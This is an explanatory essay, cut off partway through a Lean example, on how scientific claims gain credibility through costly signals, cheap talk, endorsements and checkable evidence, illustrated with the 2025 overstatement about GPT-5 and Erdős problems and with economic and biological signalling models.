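# Costly signals and verifiable demonstrations in science: how to make a claim credible, and how to judge one, when claims are cheap

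## Why a bare claim carries little information

Costly signals and verifiable demonstrations are two ways to give other people a reason to believe a scientific claim. They are needed because researchers, inventors and companies know more about their own results than the readers, editors, patent examiners and funders who judge them, and benefit from a favourable judgement whether or not the results hold up. Economists developed much of the theory in the 1970s and 1980s, often with job applicants and employers in mind, and it applies to science with few changes. The *claimant* is the person or body that makes a claim and gains if others believe it, and the *audience* is everyone who must decide whether to believe it.

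### Ten Erdős problems

In October 2025 Kevin Weil, a vice president at OpenAI, wrote on X that OpenAI's model GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems", all of them open for decades. The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős left behind thousands of questions, and the mathematician Thomas Bloom keeps a website that lists many of them and marks each one open or solved. Bloom replied that the post was "a dramatic misrepresentation". GPT-5 had found existing papers that solved the problems, and "open" on the site meant only that Bloom knew of no such paper. The head of Google DeepMind, a rival laboratory, called the affair embarrassing, the post disappeared, and OpenAI staff who had spread it apologised (Nusca, 2025, *Did OpenAI’s latest AI model solve famously difficult math problems?*).

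The work behind the post was sound. According to Scientific American's *Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math?*, Mehtaab Sawhney, a mathematician at Columbia University, entered Problem 339 into ChatGPT and got back a reference to a solution. Sawhney and Mark Sellke of OpenAI then found nine more. eWeek's *GPT-5’s Math ‘Breakthrough’ Gets F-Minus for Hype* (2025) quotes an accurate early report from Sébastien Bubeck, also of OpenAI, who wrote on 12 October that the model had "solved" Problem 339 by finding that someone had solved it 20 years earlier. Later posts dropped the quotation marks around "solved". The Decoder pointed to the phrase "found solutions", which could equally describe a new proof or a successful literature search.

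Weil's post took seconds to write, and it would have taken just as long if GPT-5 had proved ten new theorems. Checking it took longer, because someone had to obtain each old paper and make sure that it answered the question. *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (Bubeck, Coester and colleagues, 2025) describes the references as generally easy to verify, but some of its own examples needed care. The answer to Problem 1043 is in a side comment between two theorems in a 1961 paper, and most of the supporting work is in an earlier article in German. The answer to Problem 515 follows from a paper that never mentions Erdős, but only if that paper's definition of a certain class of functions is broad enough.

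If the claim that GPT-5 had solved ten Erdős problems had come with a list of the problem numbers and a proof or citation for each, readers would have seen a 1961 paper next to Problem 1043 and known at once that GPT-5 was not the first to solve it. Had the claim been true, ten proofs would have shown that the problems now had answers, but not that the answers were new. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) describes how Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, ran into that difficulty two months later. On Christmas morning he posted an AI-generated proof of Problem 333 as the first of its kind, and within hours another user pointed to a 1977 paper in which Erdős himself had resolved the problem.

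### The basic terms

*Hidden information* is anything relevant that the claimant knows and the audience does not. For example, a chemist may know that the yield reported in a paper was the best of nine runs, while the referee sees only that yield. In the Erdős case, Sawhney and Sellke knew where the solutions had come from, but most readers of Weil's post did not.

Hidden information does little harm on its own. A technician who reports a spoiled sample knows something the head of the laboratory does not, but the head has little reason to doubt the report because both want the experiment to work. The audience has more reason for doubt when there is a *conflict of interest*, which here means that the claimant wants the audience to believe the claim even if it is false. A drug's maker has this conflict because its sales depend on what doctors believe.

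*Cheap talk* is a statement that costs the same, usually nothing, whether it is true or false, and that the audience cannot check directly. "We repeated the experiment three times with the same result" is cheap talk if the paper comes without the records. Weil's post gave no problem numbers, so it was cheap talk to nearly all its readers, though not to Bloom.

A *signal* is an observable act from which the audience infers something it cannot observe. When a company pays for a large trial of its own drug, outsiders learn something about what it privately expects. A signal *separates* good claims from bad ones when it is worth sending only if the claim is good. Claims *pool* when the same signal accompanies both good and bad ones. Claims in cover letters to journals pool, since almost every author calls the work important. A journal could instead let authors leave a deposit and return it only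 if another laboratory got the same result. Authors who doubted their findings would tend not to pay, which would separate them from the rest.

A *demonstration* is an act or object that a false claimant would find hard or impossible to produce. Someone who says they have factored a 300-digit number can write down the factors, and anyone with a computer can multiply them to check. An *endorsement* is a statement by a third party that a claim or claimant should be believed, such as a referee's report or a letter of recommendation.

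### How far evidence should move belief

Bayes' rule gives the size of the change. Its simplest form uses odds. A probability of one in ten is odds of 1 to 9, meaning one true claim for every nine false ones.

odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio

likelihood ratio = (probability of the evidence if the claim is true) ÷ (probability of the evidence if it is false)

Take a field in which one claim in ten is true. Every true claimant asserts success, and so do 90% of the false ones. The likelihood ratio of the assertion is 1 ÷ 0.9, or about 1.11, and the odds go from 1:9 to 1.11:9. Belief rises from 10% to 11%. Now ask for a demonstration that 80% of true claimants and 2% of false ones can pass. The likelihood ratio is 0.8 ÷ 0.02 = 40, the odds become 40:9, and belief after a pass is about 82%. The same arithmetic for 1,000 claims, 100 of them true:

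| What the audience observes | True claims | False claims | Likelihood ratio | Belief that the claim is true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 100 | 900 | – | 10% |
| An assertion of success | 100 | 810 | 1.11 | 11% |
| A passed demonstration | 80 | 18 | 40 | 82% |
| A failed demonstration | 20 | 882 | 0.20 | 2% |

The test's power comes mostly from letting through only 2% of false claimants. If it let through two more in every hundred, the likelihood ratio would halve from 40 to 20. Turning away forty more true claimants in every hundred would have the same effect. The ratio doesn't depend on sincerity, so a false claimant who believes the claim counts the same as a liar.

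A language model could realistically give confident answers to about 90% of mathematical problems. Lauren Williams, a Harvard mathematician who helped set research problems for language models in early 2026, told Scientific American that a model will come up with a solution 90% of the time "and sound confident about it".

The starting odds are harder to find, because people seldom report failures. In The Decoder's *Terence Tao says GPT-5.2 Pro cracked an Erdős problem*, the mathematician Terence Tao gives that as a reason not to infer success rates from announced solutions. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) does report failures. The team ran a Google DeepMind research agent on 700 problems that Bloom's site listed as open. The agent's own checking step left 212 candidate solutions, and mathematicians could give a definite grade to 200 of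 them. They judged 137 fundamentally flawed and 63 technically correct. Only 13 of the 63 answered the question Erdős had meant to ask; the other 50 solved a misstated or misread version of it.

A reader who met one of those 200 candidates should therefore have started with a probability of 6.5%. All of them had come through as apparent solutions, so among them an assertion of success had a likelihood ratio of exactly 1 and did not change that probability. A perfect check of the reasoning would have discarded the 137 flawed candidates and kept 63, of which 13 were what the reader wanted, raising the probability to about 21%. Eight of the 13 turned out to have solutions in the literature already, so after the same check the probability that a candidate was both correct and new would be only 5 in 63, or about 8%. A likelihood ratio always applies to a particular claim, and a test that settles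 whether a proof is valid may provide little evidence about whether it matters or who found it first.

### When cheap talk still informs

An audience can reasonably believe a claim it cannot check if the speaker has no reason to lie. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) gives the example of a job applicant, Sally, who knows whether her ability is high or low, and an employer who thinks the two equally likely. The employer wants to give her a demanding job if her ability is high and an easy job if it is low. If her ability is high, Sally gets a payoff of 2 from the demanding job and 0 from the easy one, which bores her. If it is low, she gets 0 from the demanding job, which overwhelms her, and 1 from the easy one. Either way, she prefers the job the employer wants to give her, so she states her ability truthfully and the employer believes her.

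Sally's claim to high ability becomes uninformative if one payoff changes. If the demanding job pays so well, and performance is so hard to monitor, that a less able Sally also gets 2 from it, both kinds of applicant will claim high ability. The employer then learns nothing from the claim and, on Farrell and Rabin's figures, does best to give everyone the easy job. An able Sally who tells the truth gets 0 instead of 2. Scientists with sound results suffer the same kind of loss when readers have learned to discount everyone's claims.

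Most scientific claims lie between these cases. An author may want readers to think a result is somewhat more important than it is, but not to base a research programme on a trivial result. Crawford and Sobel (1982) proved in *Strategic Information Transmission* that talk under such conditions can carry information, but only in coarse categories.

For example, suppose the importance of a result is equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 100, and authors want readers to believe a figure 10 points above the truth. Exact figures would not be credible, because authors would add 10, readers would learn to subtract 10, authors would then add 20, and so on. But authors can still communicate honestly with two broad words, "modest" for anything below 30 and "major" for anything above. Readers who hear "modest" guess 15, the middle of its range, and readers who hear "major" guess 65. An author whose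 result deserves 20 would like readers to think 30. "Modest" falls 15 points short of that and "major" overshoots by 35, so the author chooses "modest", the honest word. A bias of 10 points is too large for a third category to work, and once the bias reaches 25 points, even the two words convey no information. Crawford and Sobel's general result is that communication is more informative when the two sides' preferences are more alike.

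Farrell and Rabin suggest that, in practice, people start from the ordinary meaning of the words and then ask, "Why would she want me to think that?" An author who reports a flaw in their own published work has little to gain from a false report, so readers can usually believe it.

Reputation can also make a bare claim informative, because a claimant who expects to make other claims later has something to lose if this one proves false. If fear of exposure cut the share of false claimants who assert success from 90% to 30%, the same assertion would raise belief from 10% to 27%. This works only where exposure is likely and the claimant cares about later dealings. It also does little to prevent honest errors. OpenAI had a great deal of reputation at stake in October 2025, and exposure came quickly, but fear of exposure can't deter a mistake that the claimant hasn't noticed. It can give people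 a reason to look for mistakes before they speak. Feng and colleagues held back their results while they searched the literature and consulted outside experts, and their count of apparently new solutions fell from nine to five.

### Three routes to credibility

When neither shared interests nor reputation is enough to make a claim credible, the claimant can bear a cost that would deter false claims, offer evidence that the audience can check, or find a third party to vouch for the claim.

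The deposit described above is a costly signal. It shows that the author expected to get the money back, but it gives no direct evidence about the experiment. The amount matters less than whether an author with a bad result would refuse to pay it.

Checkable evidence can support a claim even when it takes no effort to provide, because a false claimant has nothing equivalent to show. Sawhney and Sellke already had their ten references, and posting them would have taken a minute. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, an economic theory paper, places two families of models at opposite ends of a range. In cheap talk, people can lie at will, while in verifiable disclosure they can withhold information but cannot lie. Near the verifiable end, if a true claimant could easily produce the proof or the data, an audience that sees neither has reason to trust the claim less. But somebody has to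 check the evidence, and few people can judge whether a paper on complex functions answers Problem 515.

A third party's endorsement spares the audience the work of checking a claim, but it is itself a claim, made by someone with their own information and interests. It is informative only to the extent that the endorser is knowledgeable and has reason to be careful.

Claimants often combine the routes, as OpenAI did in its later announcements. In May 2026 an internal model disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can be the same distance apart. The company released the proof with a companion paper. Quanta Magazine reports that nine leading mathematicians commented in that paper on the proof's correctness and importance. On 1 August the company released ten more results. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports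 that each came with a certificate that a computer can check.

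## Working out whether a cost separates true claims from false ones

### The market for lemons

George Akerlof (1970), in *The Market for "Lemons"*, worked out what happens when sellers know the quality of their goods but buyers can't, taking used cars as his example. After some months an owner has a good idea whether a car is sound or a "lemon" (a bad car). Buyers can't tell, so both kinds sell for the same price. Owners of lemons are happy to sell at that price, but it is too low for owners of sound cars, who tend to keep them. The cars on sale are then worse than the average car on the road, so buyers offer less, and more owners of decent cars withdraw.

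In Akerlof's numerical version, the whole market disappears. Car quality varies evenly from 0 to 2. A car of quality x is worth x to its owner and 1.5x to a buyer, so every sale at a suitable price would leave both better off. At a price of 1, owners offer only cars of quality below 1. Their average quality is 0.5, so the average car is worth 0.75 to a buyer. If the price falls to 0.75, the average quality falls to 0.375, and the average car is worth about 0.56 to a buyer. At any price, the average car on offer is worth at most three-quarters of that price to a buyer, so nobody buys.

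Akerlof concluded that dishonesty does harm by preventing honest trades as well as by cheating people. Something similar can happen in research. Readers who can't tell careful papers from careless ones give them all the same moderate trust. A laboratory that spends an extra year on control experiments raises the average quality of papers in its field, but it shares the resulting trust with laboratories that skipped the controls. Unlike the car owner, who stops selling, the laboratory will probably keep publishing, but it has less reason to take care.

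Some remedies shift the risk to the seller. A guarantee makes the seller pay if the car breaks down, which costs little for a sound car but a lot for a lemon. Akerlof also listed brand names, which let disappointed customers retaliate by shopping elsewhere, and licences, such as doctors'. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2001) called his article probably the single most important contribution to its field when he shared that year's economics prize. Michael Spence, who also shared the prize, had worked out when a seller's spending can reveal quality.

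### Spence's schooling model

In Spence (1973), *Job Market Signaling*, the sellers are job applicants. Weaker workers are worth 1 to an employer and stronger workers are worth 2. The employer can't tell them apart when hiring but can see how much schooling each has had, though schooling doesn't make anyone better at the job. An amount y of schooling costs a weaker worker y, counting money, time and effort, and a stronger worker only y/2.

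Suppose the employer believes that anyone with at least y* units of schooling is strong and pays them 2, and pays everyone else 1. Pay rises only at y*, so each worker chooses either zero units or exactly y*. Weaker workers choose zero if 2 − y* is less than 1, which requires y* to be above 1. Stronger workers choose y* if 2 − y*/2 is more than 1, which requires y* to be below 2.

| Schooling required (y*) | Weaker worker's pay after costs | Stronger worker's pay after costs | Pay without schooling | Who enrols |
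|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.6 | 1 | Everyone |
| 1.2 | 0.8 | 1.4 | 1 | Stronger only |
| 1.8 | 0.2 | 1.1 | 1 | Stronger only |
| 2.5 | −0.5 | 0.75 | 1 | Nobody |

At 1.2 or 1.8 the employer's belief proves correct, because everyone with the schooling is worth 2. Economists call such a state an *equilibrium*, meaning that nobody can do better by changing only their own behaviour. At 0.8 the belief fails, because the employer finds weak workers among the graduates and stops paying every graduate 2.

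Any requirement between 1 and 2 sorts the workers perfectly, and nothing in the model makes employers choose the lowest. Spence showed that two equally able groups could even face different requirements if employers judged them separately. For example, men might need 1.1 units and women 1.9. Meeting the requirement would then cost a strong woman 0.95 and an equally strong man 0.55, and employers would see no evidence that they were wrong. Journals could in principle set different requirements for authors from unknown and famous universities in the same way.

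If schooling costs weak and strong workers the same, it can't separate them, because any requirement that deters weak workers also deters strong ones. Everyone may still get the schooling. Suppose half the workers are weak, each unit of schooling costs every worker 1, and the employer treats anyone with less than 0.4 units as weak. Workers with 0.4 units are paid the average value, 1.5, and keep 1.1 after the cost of schooling. Those who refuse get 1, so everyone complies. The employer learns nothing and never meets an unschooled worker who might disprove the rule. Spence concluded that there can be "stable prerequisites for jobs that convey no information".

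A difference in cost is necessary, then, but it may not be enough. If schooling came only in blocks of 1 or 3 units, neither block would separate strong workers from weak ones, because 3 units would cost a strong worker 1.5 to gain 1, and 1 unit would cost a weak worker no more than the worker gained. The cost also has to depend on the quality being judged. Writing a paper in polished English costs a fluent writer less than it costs others, so the polish is evidence of fluency but gives readers very little information about the experiment.

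### Peacocks and the cost of lying

Biologists met the same problem in animals. A peahen benefits from choosing a healthy mate, but even an unhealthy peacock benefits from seeming healthy. *The Handicap Principle* (Penn and Számadó, 2019) traces the best-known answer to Amotz Zahavi, who argued in 1975 that a peacock's train is a reliable signal because it is a burden. He later argued that waste itself made signals believable, and extended the idea to all animal signals as the "handicap principle".

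Many biologists resisted the idea until Alan Grafen published a mathematical model in 1990. In it, a male's chance of survival is his quality, a number between 0 and 1, raised to the power of his signal's size. Each extra unit of signal size therefore cuts a male's chance of survival by 30% if his quality is 0.7, and by 50% if it is 0.5. Better males can benefit from growing larger signals, so females can infer quality from size. Grafen argued that the model vindicated Zahavi, and most of the field agreed.

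Lachmann, Számadó and Bergstrom (2001), in *Cost and conflict in animal signals and human language*, then showed that honest signals need not cost anything. In their simplest example, an animal can signal any quality up to its own for free, but dies if it signals more. Every animal therefore signals its true quality, and none incurs the penalty. They also proved that less drastic penalties can keep signals honest, with the cost of honest signals as small as one likes, provided that the cost rises steeply enough just above an animal's true quality.

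Lachmann and colleagues compared the peacock's tail with the male sparrow's black bib, which indicates how well he fights. A bib costs almost nothing to grow, but other sparrows attack a weak bird with a large one. Sparrows can test a rival by starting a fight, while a peahen can't inspect a male's genes before she mates. The researchers therefore predicted that signals would be cheap where the audience can check them or shares the sender's interests, and costly elsewhere. Severe punishment requires an accurate check, because if sparrows often misread bibs, honest birds get into fights too.

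Penn and Számadó argue that Grafen misinterpreted the 1990 model. In that model, a poor-quality male doesn't exaggerate because the harm to his survival would outweigh the extra matings. The total that honest males invest is irrelevant, and none of it is wasted, since each invests the amount that brings him the best return. Számadó, Zachar and colleagues (2023) generalised the result in *Honesty in signalling games is maintained by trade-offs rather than costs*. The cost to honest senders can take any value without affecting stability, and it can even be negative, in which case the signal would be worth sending even if nobody responded.

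In *A general signalling theory*, Számadó, Zachar and Penn (2025) want biologists to drop the phrase "costly signalling" and speak of *trade-offs*, in which getting more of one thing means having less of another. They argue that signals are honest when good and bad senders face different trade-offs. They cite a 2022 experiment with human players that varied the trade-off and the cost of an honest signal separately. Players signalled honestly whenever the trade-off depended on their type, whether the honest signal cost them money, cost nothing or earned them money.

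The peacock itself is an awkward example for Zahavi. Számadó and colleagues list two studies of the train, from 2014 and 2016, among many that failed to support the predictions of costly signalling. Penn and Számadó cite the same two against the assumption that such signals are very costly to produce. A train that is easy for a healthy bird to grow could still be informative if a sickly bird could not grow one, so the studies are evidence against waste as the explanation but leave open whether the train is honest. The critics also cite a 1982 experiment that altered the tails of male widowbirds, and they interpret it as showing that long tails are a beneficial investment. That evidence seems weaker to me than to them, because Zahavi also expected males to gain matings from the burden.

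In *Honest signalling made simple*, Chisausky, Bergstrom and colleagues defend part of the older view. They accept that the handicap principle is false as a universal law, but hold that costs incurred by honest senders are one of several ways to keep signals honest. The size of those costs depends on how the cost rises as the signal grows. If it jumps at the point of exaggeration, honest senders incur almost no cost. If it rises gradually, a slight exaggeration adds little cost, so senders keep enlarging their signals until a further increase costs as much as it gains. All senders then incur a cost, and the audience can still tell them apart.

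Fromhage and Henshaw (2022), in *The balance model of honest sexual signaling*, also treat honest signals as costly but not wasteful. To illustrate their reasoning, suppose one bird has 4 units of food to invest and another has 6, and that each bird's number of offspring is its investment in display times its investment in survival. Each does best by splitting its food evenly, which gives 2 × 2 = 4 offspring for the poorer bird and 3 × 3 = 9 for the richer one. If the poorer bird copied the richer one's display of 3, it would have 1 unit left for survival and only 3 offspring. Honesty can fail in their model if survival brings sharply accelerating returns, because the richest birds may then put their extra food into survival and display less.

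Both camps accept that a signal stays honest when exaggerating would cost the sender more than the sender would gain. They disagree about how often honest animals bear high costs and about what to call the theory. Anyone judging a scientific claim can leave that dispute unresolved and ask what the same signal would have cost someone whose claim was false.

### Testing a signal

A signal separates true claims from false ones if it meets both of these conditions:

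cost to a true claimant < what a true claimant gains by being believed

cost to a false claimant > what a false claimant gains by being believed

A cost counts only if it falls on the claimant and the claimant could have avoided it by not making the claim, which is worth checking before comparing the two sides. Money that a university spent ten years ago meets neither condition.

The false claimant must then either face a higher cost or gain less. Spence's weaker workers face a higher cost. Chisausky and colleagues use nestlings begging for food to illustrate a difference in gain. Begging may attract predators equally to every chick, but a hungry chick benefits more from a worm than a full one does, so only the hungry chick finds loud begging worth the danger. Similarly, a company that builds a factory around its new catalyst spends the same amount whether or not the catalyst works, but recovers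 the money only if it does. The price of a large clinical trial can deter a drug company for the same reason. Where interests overlap enough, no cost may be necessary. Bergstrom and Lachmann, in *Signalling Among Relatives. III. Talk is cheap*, found that relatives can signal honestly without any cost, and that all of them do better that way.

The size of the difference in cost also matters. With the journal deposit, authors get their money back only after a successful replication. Suppose that true results pass this check 80% of the time and false ones 10%, and that publication is worth £1,000 to any author. The expected cost is then 20% of the deposit for authors with true results and 90% for those with false ones, so a deposit between about £1,110 and £5,000 attracts true claims and deters false ones. If publication is worth £10,000, the range moves to between about £11,100 and £50,000,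 and a £2,000 deposit would no longer deter anyone.

These calculations assume that false claimants know their claims are false. An author who is sincerely mistaken expects to pass the check and pays the deposit as readily as an author who is right. This limits how much an audience can learn from any costly signal. Suppose every true claimant sends the signal, half of the false claimants are sincere, and the signal deters all the insincere ones. The likelihood ratio is 1 ÷ 0.5 = 2, which raises a belief of 10% to 18%. If nine in ten false claimants are sincere, the ratio is 1.11 and belief rises only to 11%. A deposit can still be useful in such a field because it pays for the replication that exposes the mistake, but almost all the information then comes from the replication rather than from the author's willingness to pay.

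### An expensive laboratory, a long paper and a promise to retract

An expensive laboratory doesn't show whether a particular result is true, because it cost the same whatever this month's experiment found, and somebody other than the scientist usually paid for it. It may still be evidence about the people who work there, since funders tend to abandon groups whose results keep failing, and some measurements need costly instruments. That evidence belongs in the odds assigned before seeing the new claim, and counting it again as support for the claim would be a mistake.

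A long paper takes time to write, but probably never took false claimants much more time than true ones. Someone who ran an experiment can describe it from notes, while someone who invented it has to make up details that fit together, but padding takes both the same effort. If referees also take short papers as a sign of thin work, authors will lengthen them for the same reason that Spence's workers all bought 0.4 units of schooling, and referees will have more to read and no better idea which papers are sound. Lachmann and colleagues point out that signals which rely on production costs are vulnerable over time, since senders benefit from finding easier ways to make them. Language models have made text easier to produce in this way. Length is still informative when it consists of details that a reader can check, such as every measurement from every run, because each one could expose a false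 claimant.

A promise to retract costs nothing to make, and an author whose claim is true expects never to have to keep it. As with the free signals of Lachmann and colleagues, the cost falls on false claims. Whether that cost is large enough to deter them depends on how often other scientists expose them. Suppose that being believed is worth 10 units to an author, even if a retraction follows, and that retracting costs 30. If other scientists expose 20% of false claims, an author with a false claim expects to lose 6, less than the 10 gained, and makes the claim anyway. If they expose half, the expected loss is 15, which exceeds the gain. False claims stop being worthwhile once more than a third are exposed. An author whose claim is true, but who faces a 2% chance of a mistaken refutation, expects to lose 0.6.

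Those figures apply only if the author keeps the promise. "We will retract if we are shown to be wrong" lets the author decide whether that has happened, and an author making a false claim can always find fault with the replication. A better promise names the laboratory, the protocol, the result that would count as failure and the date, and gives the decision to an editor. The promise must also add to the author's risk, which it doesn't do if the journal would have retracted the paper in the same circumstances anyway.

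### Why the strongest claimants may skip the signal

When schooling separates the workers in Spence's model, the stronger workers get more of it, but in practice the strongest candidates often make the least effort to prove themselves. Feltovich, Harbaugh and To (2002), in *Too cool for school*, call this *countersignalling*. They observe that mediocre students answer a teacher's easy questions while the best students are embarrassed to, and that people of average education write neatly while the well educated often scribble.

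In their example, a job applicant is deciding whether to mention good school grades. Applicants are low, medium or high types, worth 400, 700 and 900 to the employer respectively, and low and high types are equally common. Medium and high types both have good grades. The interviewer will also hear from a former boss, who praises every high type, criticises every low type, and is equally likely to praise or criticise a medium type. Suppose the interviewer believes that only medium types mention their grades.

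A medium applicant who mentions their grades gets 700. One who stays silent is equally likely to be taken for high or low, and gets 650 on average. A high applicant who stays silent can count on the boss's praise and gets 900, but would get only 700 by mentioning grades. A low applicant could gain 300 by lying about grades, so applicants will keep behaving as the interviewer expects only if a lie costs at least that much.

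Countersignalling depends on the audience having other information and on the claimant not knowing exactly what it is. Without the boss's opinion, a silent high type would look the same as a low one. The opinion can be imperfect, though. If the boss misjudges high and low types a quarter of the time, a silent high applicant expects 712.50, still slightly more than the 700 for speaking. In a 1995 experiment by Feltovich and colleagues, people played one version of the game with this kind of information and one without. Play began almost identically in both, but high types learned to countersignal often in the version with the information and almost never in the other.

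A famous mathematician can post a three-page proof with no introduction and expect experts to read it. An unknown author who does the same risks being taken for one of the many people who post short, wrong proofs of famous theorems. Because the best and the worst claimants both leave out the introduction, its absence is poor evidence either way, and a reader has to go by the proof itself or by what else is known about the author. If a signal becomes too hard for middling claimants to send, they stop sending it. The strongest claimants can then no longer distinguish themselves from the middling ones by leaving it out, and may have to start sending it.

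### When everyone pays and nothing improves

A signal can separate claims perfectly and still leave everyone worse off. In Spence's example, half the workers are weak. With no schooling, an employer would pay every worker the average value, 1.5. With a schooling requirement of 1.2, weak workers get 1 and strong workers keep 1.4 after paying for school, so both groups end up with less. Output is the same as before, but schooling has used up an average of 0.3 per worker. No worker can avoid this loss by refusing school, because the employer would take a strong worker without schooling for a weak one.

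Strong workers can gain from schooling when they are rare. If 80% of workers are weak, the average wage without schooling is 1.2, so a strong worker who keeps 1.4 gains 0.2. But each weak worker loses 0.2, and the total falls. The people who gain from a signal may defend it sincerely even though it leaves the group as a whole worse off.

Spence acknowledged that sorting can have a value these sums leave out, because it may put the right people in the right jobs. In science, sorting can save readers from building on false results. Suppose a journal's checklist takes each of 80 authors three days and deters 20 others whose papers would each have wasted ten days of readers' time. The checklist takes 240 days of authors' time and saves readers 200. A two-day version that deters the same 20 would take 160 days and be worth having. Economists who model the cost of submitting to journals weigh the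 same two quantities.

Whoever sets a requirement should therefore choose the least demanding one that still deters false claims, and prefer requirements that produce something useful. A fee gives the journal money to spend on referees, and a second run of the experiment gives readers more data, but a week spent reformatting references is wasted. Penalties for exaggeration can be less of a burden than any of these, since honest authors seldom incur them, but they work only if someone can find out who exaggerated.

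## Offering evidence that others can check for themselves

Unlike a costly signal, checkable evidence such as a proof, a specimen or a working machine may require no sacrifice from an honest claimant, and the audience can judge it without considering the claimant's motives. A good check catches lies and also sincere mistakes, which costly signals do little to filter out.

### Cole's factorisation

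In 1644 the French friar Marin Mersenne included the 21-digit number 2^67 − 1 in a list of primes, numbers with no factors except themselves and 1. Édouard Lucas showed in 1876 that it isn't prime, but his method did not reveal any factors.

In October 1903 the American mathematician Frank Nelson Cole gave a talk on factoring to the American Mathematical Society. According to the mathematician Eric Temple Bell, writing decades later, Cole walked to the blackboard and worked out 2^67 − 1 without saying a word. He then multiplied 193,707,721 by 761,838,257,287, got the same answer, 147,573,952,589,676,412,927, and sat down to applause. Bell also reported that Cole had taken "three years of Sundays" to find the factors. Some of this may be embellishment, but anyone can still check the factors by multiplying them.

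Checking Cole's factors means multiplying a 9-digit number by a 12-digit one, which takes 108 small products and some addition. Finding them took much longer. Every factor of 2^67 − 1 is one more than a multiple of 134, but that still leaves about 1.4 million candidates up to the smaller of his two. With bigger numbers, computers also find multiplying much easier than factoring, and Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* notes that online encryption depends on this difference. The most famous open question in computer science, P versus NP, is whether a computer that can quickly check a solution can always find one quickly too.

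The Sundays Cole spent finding the factors did not make his result more credible. The multiplication would have been just as convincing if a stranger had handed him the two factors that morning, although the audience would have credited the wrong person. If 2^67 − 1 had been prime, no amount of work would have produced two factors. A false claim could have passed only through an arithmetic error, so the likelihood ratio was enormous.

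### What readers can infer from silence

Cole wanted to show his evidence, but some claimants would rather keep theirs to themselves. In 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately published the basic argument about what an audience should conclude when a claimant withholds evidence, Grossman in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* and Milgrom in *Good News and Bad News*.

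Suppose companies make batteries of five equally common quality levels. A level 1 battery lasts one year, a level 2 battery lasts two years, and so on. Each company has test records that prove its battery's level, which it can publish for free or withhold but can't forge. Buyers know all this, and they value a battery without published records at the average level of all batteries without published records.

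If no company publishes, that average is 3. Companies at levels 4 and 5 then gain by publishing, and once they have done so the average among the silent falls to 2. This gives level 3 a reason to publish, and the argument continues downwards:

| Value of a silent company's battery | Levels that gain by publishing | Levels still silent afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 and 5 | 1, 2 and 3 |
| 2 | 3 | 1 and 2 |
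| 1.5 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 | None | 1 |

In the end only the worst companies have nothing to gain from publishing, and buyers correctly infer that a company that doesn't publish is at level 1. The process resembles the collapse of Akerlof's used-car market, except that the better companies sell their batteries at full value instead of losing sales.

The same argument applies to vague statements. If a company proves only that its battery lasts "at least two years", buyers should assume two, because a company with a three-year battery would have proved three. By this argument, nobody needs to force claimants to disclose, because a suspicious audience gives them enough reason to do so.

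### Why some good claimants stay silent

Many researchers don't publish their data, and readers don't usually conclude that the results are as bad as possible. One reason is that someone who stays silent may have no evidence to disclose. Ronald Dye analysed this case in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985).

Suppose there are ten battery companies, two at each level, and only one of each pair has run the tests. A company without records can't prove that it has none. If the companies with records at levels 3, 4 and 5 publish, seven companies remain silent. Five of them never ran the tests, and their levels add up to 15. The other two are hiding results of 1 and 2. The average of the seven is 18 ÷ 7, or about 2.57, so an observer would now estimate a silent company's level at 2.57 instead of 1. A company that can prove level 3 still gains by publishing, but one that can prove level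 2 does better to stay silent.

The two companies with bad results benefit because some companies have no results. The level 5 company that never ran the tests loses out, since buyers value its battery at 2.57. If nine companies in ten had records, buyers would value a silent company's battery at only 1.71, and the level 2 company would publish too. Requiring every company to keep test records would therefore reveal more, even if publishing them remained voluntary. For the same reason, "we no longer have the raw data" is a better excuse in a field where people often lose their data than in one where they must archive it.

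Disclosure can also be expensive. A company that publishes its test records may help its rivals, and a laboratory may need weeks to prepare a dataset that strangers can use. Robert Verrecchia added such a cost in *Discretionary Disclosure* (1983). Suppose that every battery company has records again, but that publishing them costs the equivalent of 1.25 levels. When silence is worth 3, only level 5 gains by publishing, since 5 − 1.25 is 3.75. Silence then falls to 2.5, which is low enough to bring out level 4. It falls again to 2, but level 3 would keep only 1.75 after publishing, so the process stops with three of the five levels silent. (If buyers had been more suspicious from the start and valued silence at 1.5, level 3 would have published as well. Both outcomes are stable.)

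In Spence's model, schooling had to be costly for employers to learn anything from it. When evidence can be checked, the burden of supplying it does harm, because claimants with respectable evidence may stay silent just to avoid that burden, and the audience can't tell them from those hiding the worst evidence. An audience that wants evidence should make it easy to supply.

A claimant can also mislead with genuine evidence by choosing which parts to show. Suppose an experiment gives a positive result 80% of the time if an effect is real and 5% of the time if it isn't, so that a positive result has a likelihood ratio of 16. A claimant who runs the experiment nine times and shows only the best run will almost always have a positive result to show if the effect is real, but will also have one 37% of the time if it isn't. This lowers the likelihood ratio to about 2.7. A reader could check every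 number in the published run, find them all accurate, and still not know about the other eight runs.

Mathematical proofs don't have this weakness, because a valid proof remains valid however many attempts preceded it. When OpenAI released 722 AI-written manuscripts in October 2026, the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow noted in *Open No More* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, that the AI had solved under 10% of the problems given to it. Those failures are a reason for caution about any proof that nobody has checked, but they are irrelevant once someone has found the proof valid.

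### How a computer checks a proof

Checking a proof can be very hard. Mathematicians write proofs for other experts and leave out steps those readers can supply, and a new paper may rest on dozens of older ones. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) explains that no researcher can personally verify every result that new work needs, so mathematicians tend to rely on people they know and journals they trust. A *formal proof* includes every step, in a language precise enough for a computer to check.

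The most popular system for writing such proofs is Lean, a programming language created by Leonardo de Moura. For example, suppose someone wants to prove that the sum of two even numbers is even.

They begin with the statement. Lean needs a definition of "even", so they define a whole number n as even if n = 2k for some whole number k. The statement is then that for all whole numbers m and n, if m and n are both even, m + n is even.

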